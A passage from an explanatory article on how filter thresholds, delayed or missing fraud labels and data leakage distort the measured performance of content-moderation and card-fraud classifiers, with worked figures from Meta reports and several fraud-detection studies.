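| 1% of harmless posts are flagged | 10,890 | 8% | 10% |
| Reviewers have 2,000 posts to check | 2,000 | 36% | 28% |
| Reviewers have 1,000 posts to check | 1,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Precision is 91% | 390 | 91% | 64% |

A team that can review only 1,000 posts per million therefore misses four times as much harm as one that can review 10,890. The last row would suit a platform that removes posts automatically and wants few mistakes. Meta reports a precision of about 91% for its enforcement on Facebook, but its systems combine many detectors with human review, so the 64% is not an estimate of Meta's own miss rate.

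Bielik Guard's developers made a similar choice. They changed how the filter handled crime because the first version flagged too much. They argued that false alarms erode trust and may lead users to switch safety features off. On the 3,000 real prompts, the smaller model then raised 17 fewer false alarms but caught eight fewer harmful prompts. On those counts, the change was worthwhile only if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. On Gadzi Język, the share of harm caught fell from 70% to 56%. The developers say only the threshold handling changed, but AUC also fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.959. Moving a threshold can't change AUC, so the scores must have changed too.

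Meta's figures suggest that how a moderation system is run matters at a much larger scale. In 2025 the company set out to remove fewer posts by mistake, and according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it cut these mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to users sharing more such content.

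The figure later reached 0.19–0.20%, then fell to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 after Meta adjusted its detection technology, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By spring 2026 it was back above 0.20%, which Meta attributes to world events. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement. A change in reviewer training also affected the measurements, making nudity on Instagram appear to increase.

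False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because reviewers see them every day and users complain about them. If 0.1% of posts are harmful and a filter catches 90% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 accepted posts to find one miss. Wróbel and colleagues didn't have the resources to label all 3,000 of their prompts, so they labelled only those that at least one filter had flagged. As a result, they couldn't report a miss rate for real traffic.

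## What does fraud detection show, where many frauds are never labelled?

Banks, like the researchers who tested the Polish filters, mostly check what a filter has already flagged. For banks, this affects training as well as testing, because a fraud that nobody notices stays in the records as a legitimate payment, and the next filter learns from it to treat similar payments as safe.

### Where fraud labels come from

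Investigators supply some of the labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at the payments company Worldline that handles about 200,000 card transactions a day. Each day, investigators contact the holders of the 100 cards it rates riskiest. About 0.2% of transactions, or 400 a day, are fraudulent, so these checks probably miss many frauds.

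Other labels come from customers who complain, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some people rarely check their statements. Victims surveyed in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) said they noticed the fraud within an hour in 70% of cases when they learned of it from a notification, and in 39% of cases when they found it on a statement. The researchers suspect the 39% figure is too high because some people may have counted from the moment they opened the statement.

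*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) uses bank records to show that one real system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and reports that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

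### How missing labels move the threshold

Let p(x) be the true probability that a payment with features x is fraudulent. Suppose somebody labels a share c of all frauds, and that chance alone decides which ones. The records call a payment fraudulent only if it is a fraud and somebody labelled it, so a filter that fits the records well learns the score

s(x) = c × p(x)

The filter refuses a payment when s(x) is above the threshold t, which is the same as

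p(x) > t / c

The table shows the true probability at which the filter starts to refuse, for the usual 50% threshold and for the 4% that suited a $1,000 payment in Elkan's example:

| Share of frauds labelled | Threshold set at 50% | Threshold set at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 83% | 6.7% |
| 40% | refuses nothing | 10% |

If 60% of frauds are labelled (c = 0.6), a bank that refuses payments scoring 50% or more will still accept some that are 80% likely to be fraudulent. The bank believes it is refusing every payment that is more likely fraudulent than not. If c is below 0.5, no score can reach 50%, so the filter accepts every payment.

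The harm this does depends on the threshold. Suppose the airport scanner from the first section learned from records that included only 60% of the weapons. If it were set for accuracy, it would miss 71% of weapons instead of 51%. If it were set to open any bag with at least a 1% chance of containing a weapon, it would miss 9% instead of 7%.

This is purely an offset error, so a bank that knows c can correct it by multiplying its threshold by c. With c = 0.6, a 50% threshold becomes 30%. The labelled frauds are also a random sample of all frauds, so the miss rate measured on them is right on average.

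### When the old filter chooses the labels

The chance that a fraud gets labelled depends on the kind of fraud, so c becomes c(x). Suppose investigators identify every fraud that the current filter flags, while customers report 40% of the rest. The next filter gives a score of 0.36 to a payment that the current filter accepts but that is 90% likely to be fraudulent. It gives 0.51 to a payment that the current filter flags and that is 51% likely to be fraudulent. At a 50% threshold, the next filter refuses the second payment and accepts the first, even though the first is much more likely to be fraudulent.

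The next filter can't refuse any payment the current one accepts, because none of those payments scores above 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch the first payment, but the filter would also refuse flagged payments with only a 35% chance of fraud. This is a shape error, because the payments are ranked in the wrong order, and it can carry over from each filter to the next.

The measured miss rate can be too low because it leaves out frauds that were never labelled. Suppose that out of 1,000 frauds, the current filter catches 500 and customers report 200 of the others. If the next filter catches the same 500, the bank will measure a miss rate of 200 out of 700, or 29%, when the true rate is 50%.

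A bank could instead train only on payments that somebody investigated. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, prove that this doesn't bias the fitting procedure if the choice of cases depends only on what the investigators already know. The bank can then update its estimates as if the cases were a random sample. But if an insurer's model underestimates the risk of fraud in one type of claim, and investigators check only the highest-scoring claims, they may never examine the claims that would correct the model.

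Revelas and colleagues propose selecting claims for investigation at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. A claim rated at 20% is then 20 times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 1%, but either could be chosen. In their simulations, this strategy led to the correct model, while always choosing the highest-rated claims sometimes did not. They conjecture, but have not proved, the general conditions under which the strategy succeeds.

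### What happened with real card payments

Carcillo and colleagues tested random checks on 12 million Worldline transactions over 60 days. Using five of the 100 daily checks on random transactions gave worse results than using all 100 on the riskiest ones. However, five a day is only 300 random checks in total, which would find less than one fraud on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. The test could show what is lost by checking fewer high-risk transactions, but was too short to show much of what random checks might find.

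Another change that helped was to add 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data each day and label them all legitimate. This raised precision among the 100 daily alerts by 5.84%. About two of the 1,000 added transactions would have been frauds, wrongly labelled, but the rest gave the filter examples of ordinary payments, which it could not get from alerts alone. So treating unlabelled payments as legitimate can improve a filter compared with training on alerts only. However, precision among alerts doesn't count frauds outside them, so this result doesn't show whether the filter missed fewer frauds overall.

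### Does waiting for late labels help?

Suppose a bank trains a filter on yesterday's payments and counts every payment without a complaint as legitimate. By the delay figures above, the bank has identified only about 30% of the compromised cards it will eventually block. With c = 0.3 and a 50% threshold, a filter trained on that day alone would refuse no payments. If the bank waits ten days, c is much higher, but the training data contain none of the newest frauds.

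The Worldline system combines two classifiers to limit this problem. One learns from older transactions whose labels have mostly settled, and the other from investigators' recent findings. The second reacts faster to new frauds, but it learns only from the alerts, so it is more likely to miss the kinds of fraud that the old filter missed.

Waiting also can't reveal frauds that nobody ever reports. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay that depends on neither the filter nor the label only makes performance estimates out of date. If either one affects which labels arrive, the estimates are biased. In fraud detection, both do, because an alert prompts an investigation and customers complain about frauds far more than about legitimate payments.

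### How many random audits does a bank need?

Auditors who check a random sample of the payments the filter accepted can find frauds that the filter and the customers both missed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that even these audits can't guarantee today's fraud rate without a further assumption, because the labels received so far are compatible with all of today's approved payments being legitimate and with all of them being fraudulent. A bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

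Suppose a bank wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the payments it approves are fraudulent. If the fraud rate were constant, 2,995 random audits that found no fraud would be enough. But suppose the audits are 30 days old on average, and the bank allows for the rate rising by 0.001 percentage points a day. The bank then has to use the audits to show a rate below 0.07%, which takes about 4,280 of them. Deng's full method requires more audits, because it splits the allowed chance of error across all the thresholds and dates the bank considers.

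These audits take time from the same analysts that automation is supposed to free. On the public card data described below, Deng's method automated 67% of decisions, assuming that fraud rates didn't change, but analysts still had to review 46% of all payments. That included the third of payments that remained manual, plus audits of what appears to be about one in five automated decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually increased the total work.

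Deng simulated the audits by revealing labels already in the data. Such an audit can't find a fraud that the original bank overlooked, so the test is better evidence about workload than about how many hidden frauds real auditors would find.

### Can a bank estimate how many frauds it misses?

If some payments are certain to be fraudulent, p(x) = 1 for those payments, and a well-fitted filter gives them a score of c, the share of frauds that are labelled. This is the highest score it gives, so c can be read from the scores. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to data where no case is certain to be fraudulent. If the highest score is 0.6 and the riskiest cases are at least 90% likely to be fraudulent, c is between 0.6 and 0.67.

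They tested their full method, which estimates c and the probabilities together, on simulated data with 45 frauds, of which 15 had no label. The correct c was 67%:

| How the labels went missing | Average estimate of c | Average estimate of hidden frauds (true number 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81% | 7.0 |
| Least suspicious frauds first | 87% | 4.5 |

The method underestimated the hidden frauds in both cases, and more so in the realistic one. Its 80% uncertainty ranges for c contained the true value 47% of the time with random labels and 2% with selective ones.

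It was better at ranking suspects, particularly with information that the labelling process hadn't affected. When the least suspicious frauds lacked labels, a model using only each unit's own features ranked a hidden fraud above a legitimate case 58% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Adding a network of links between units raised this to 72%.

Bourazas and colleagues then applied the method to 550 Greek energy firms that the tax authority had prioritised for inspection. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37. The other firms had either passed an inspection or not had one, and the method treated all of them as possible offenders. It estimated c at about 86%, with around five offenders still hidden. At that c, a 50% threshold would act like a 58% threshold. The simulations suggest the true shortage of labels could be larger.

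The authority had already reinspected two of the six firms the method ranked most suspicious and found violations at both. It chose the other four for follow-up inspections. The violations support the ranking, though two firms are a very small sample, and they don't confirm the estimate of c.

### The public card dataset

Much of the research on fraud filters uses one public dataset of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 (0.17%) are labelled fraudulent. To protect privacy, the publishers replaced most of the original features with 28 mathematical combinations of them.

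Musayev used this dataset as the starting point for the 45-task study mentioned earlier. A random forest reached an F1 of 0.861 with the usual 50% threshold, and tuning the threshold gained nothing. Other models needed very different thresholds:

| Model | Training data | Tuned threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | As recorded | 0.12 | 0.767 |
| Random forest | As recorded | 0.42 | 0.859 |
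| Random forest | SMOTE | 0.73 | 0.838 |
| Gradient boosting | SMOTE | 0.98 | 0.842 |
| Neural network | SMOTE | 0.98 | 0.820 |

For logistic regression, the default of 0.5 was too permissive. For boosting and the neural network, after SMOTE had made the classes equal in size, it was much too strict. These judgements use F1 as the standard, and a short calculation shows what that standard asks for:

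F1 = 2 × frauds caught / (payments refused + all frauds)

F1 is twice the number of frauds refused, divided by the number of payments refused plus the total number of frauds. Refusing one more payment that has probability p of being fraudulent adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. A calibrated filter with a best F1 of 0.86 should therefore refuse payments whose probability of fraud is above 0.43.

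The forest's tuned threshold of 0.42 is almost exactly that, which explains why moving it from 0.5 gained so little. If logistic regression were calibrated, it should refuse at about 0.38, but its tuned threshold was 0.12, so its scores near the boundary were probably too low. After SMOTE, boosting's scores there were probably too high, as expected from the earlier results on resampling and calibration.

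The offset did not account for every error. Without SMOTE, boosting had an F1 of 0.589, and tuning the threshold added only 0.057. With SMOTE and tuning, F1 reached 0.842, and AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.97, so SMOTE greatly improved the ranking. The poor ranking without SMOTE was probably due to the particular boosting program or its settings, because *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Popova and Gardi, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.843 for a different boosting program trained on the same data, unaltered.

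### F1 is not cost

A cut-off of 0.43 implies that a missed fraud is only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. This cut-off is far too permissive for the $1,000 payment in Elkan's example, where the cut-off is 0.04.

Popova and Gardi's results show how far the two standards can diverge. They kept the threshold at 50% and tested each filter on 123 frauds and 71,079 legitimate payments. These counts follow from their percentages:

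| Model | Training data | Frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | As recorded | 78 | 14 |
| Logistic regression | SMOTE | 109 | about 1,680 |
| Random forest | As recorded | 97 | 6 |
| Random forest | SMOTE | 103 | about 150 |
| Random forest | Undersampled | 118 | about 1,300 |

With SMOTE, the forest caught six more frauds but raised about 147 more false alarms, and its F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.54. If a bank must choose between the two versions and considers a missed fraud more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm, it should still prefer the one trained with SMOTE.

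The forest raised six false alarms, and 94% of the payments it refused were labelled frauds. If only a random 60% of frauds had labels, then at most about 60% of the payments that any filter refused could be labelled frauds. A large random shortage of labels is therefore unlikely in this dataset. Labels could still be missing for frauds among the kinds of payment that the bank's own alerts did not cover, because the forest would learn to accept those payments too and they would not lower the 94%.

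### Forty-five tasks instead of one

A researcher who stopped at the card data might conclude that random forests don't need threshold tuning. Musayev repeated the experiment on 45 tasks and found that forests gained the most from it. The table shows the average change in F1 compared with the same model at the default threshold:

| Model | Tuning alone | SMOTE and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
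| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Musayev concludes that SMOTE helps on average, but the comparison is with models that had neither SMOTE nor tuning. Compared with tuning alone, SMOTE made three of the four models worse. All of the average benefit comes from the neural network.

The gain from tuning also depended on how rare the unsafe class was:

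| Common examples per rare one | Average change in F1 from tuning |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | −0.009 |
| 5 to 15 | +0.045 |
| 15 to 40 | +0.120 |
| 40 to 100 | +0.100 |
| Over 100 | +0.045 |

The forest probably gained nothing from tuning on the card data because its default was already close to the best value. Musayev attributes both this result and the decline beyond 100 to 1 to the shortage of rare validation examples discussed earlier. But each validation set from the card data had about 79 frauds, and logistic regression gained as much from tuning on that data as it did across the 45 tasks.

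The decline beyond 100 to 1 is also weak evidence about real data. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, and the other 15 come from three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. None of the real tasks is more imbalanced than 21 to 1.

Musayev set the ratios of common to rare examples in the synthetic tasks as high as 1,000 to 1, but none came out above 178 to 1. This is probably because the standard generator, by default, gives 1% of examples a random label. Half of those labels are "rare", so at least 0.5% of all examples end up in the rare class. If Musayev kept this default, most rare examples in the twelve most imbalanced tasks had random labels, and no threshold could pick them out. Wrong labels would then partly explain the smaller gain.

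Measuring calibration first didn't show which models needed their thresholds tuned, since the correlation between calibration error and the gain in F1 was −0.09. This may be because calibration error averages over all inputs, and nearly all of them score close to zero when the unsafe class is rare. Tuning depends on the few scores near the threshold. Musayev recommends always tuning on separate validation data, since it takes little effort.

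### Which published recall figures are unreliable?

Some studies of the card data report catching nearly every fraud. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed 20 published methods and found that many probably had *leakage*, meaning that information from the test data got into training.

The most common form is to apply SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets. Balancing the card data this way turns 492 frauds into 284,315, so more than 99.8% of the frauds in the test set are synthetic. Each synthetic fraud lies on a line between two real ones, and the filter has probably trained on one or both of those, or on other points along the same line. Recall, the share of frauds caught, then measures how well the filter recognises near-copies of its training data.

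These are some of the figures that the review puts in doubt:

| Method | Reported recall | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with SMOTE | 100% | SMOTE before the split |
| Neural network with a SMOTE variant | 100% | Oversampling before the split |
| AdaBoost with SMOTE | 99.9% | SMOTE before the split |
| Boosted recurrent network with a SMOTE variant | 99.6% | Published procedure suggests balancing the whole dataset |
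| Recurrent network with a SMOTE variant | 97.8% | Balancing before the split |

Another recurrent network on Hayat and Magnier's list reached 99.6% recall without any balancing, so its result doesn't have this flaw. They object to its precision of only 50%, which depends on where the threshold is set.

They deliberately built a leaky filter to show how strong the effect is. It had 94% recall and 98% precision with no hidden layer, and 99.9% recall and 99% precision with 16 hidden neurons. They didn't run the same networks without the leak, so we can't tell how much of this performance came from it.

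Popova and Gardi provide a rough comparison because they report splitting the data before applying SMOTE. Their neural network had 85% recall and 99.9% precision on a balanced test set, and 82% recall and 61% precision on the original test set. This suggests that the leak mainly inflates recall, and that the high precision comes from testing on data in which half the payments are fraudulent. At the real fraud rate, even the leaky network with 16 hidden neurons would have about 18% precision.

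Popova and Gardi's undersampling test may have leaked training data into the test set. They appear to have split the undersampled data separately from the original data, so roughly three quarters of the frauds in the original test set could also have been in the undersampled training set. The count of 118 frauds caught by the undersampled forest may therefore be too high. The count of 1,300 false alarms is more reliable, because that training set held only 372 of the 284,315 legitimate payments.

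Musayev's protocol avoids these leaks by fitting SMOTE and choosing the threshold on data separate from the test set. But it splits payments at random, so a filter can be trained on a fraud from the afternoon and tested on a similar one from that morning. A bank's filter has to catch frauds that happen after the ones it was trained on. The card data record the time of each payment, so researchers could train on the first day and test on the second, although a single day gives fraudsters little time to change their methods.
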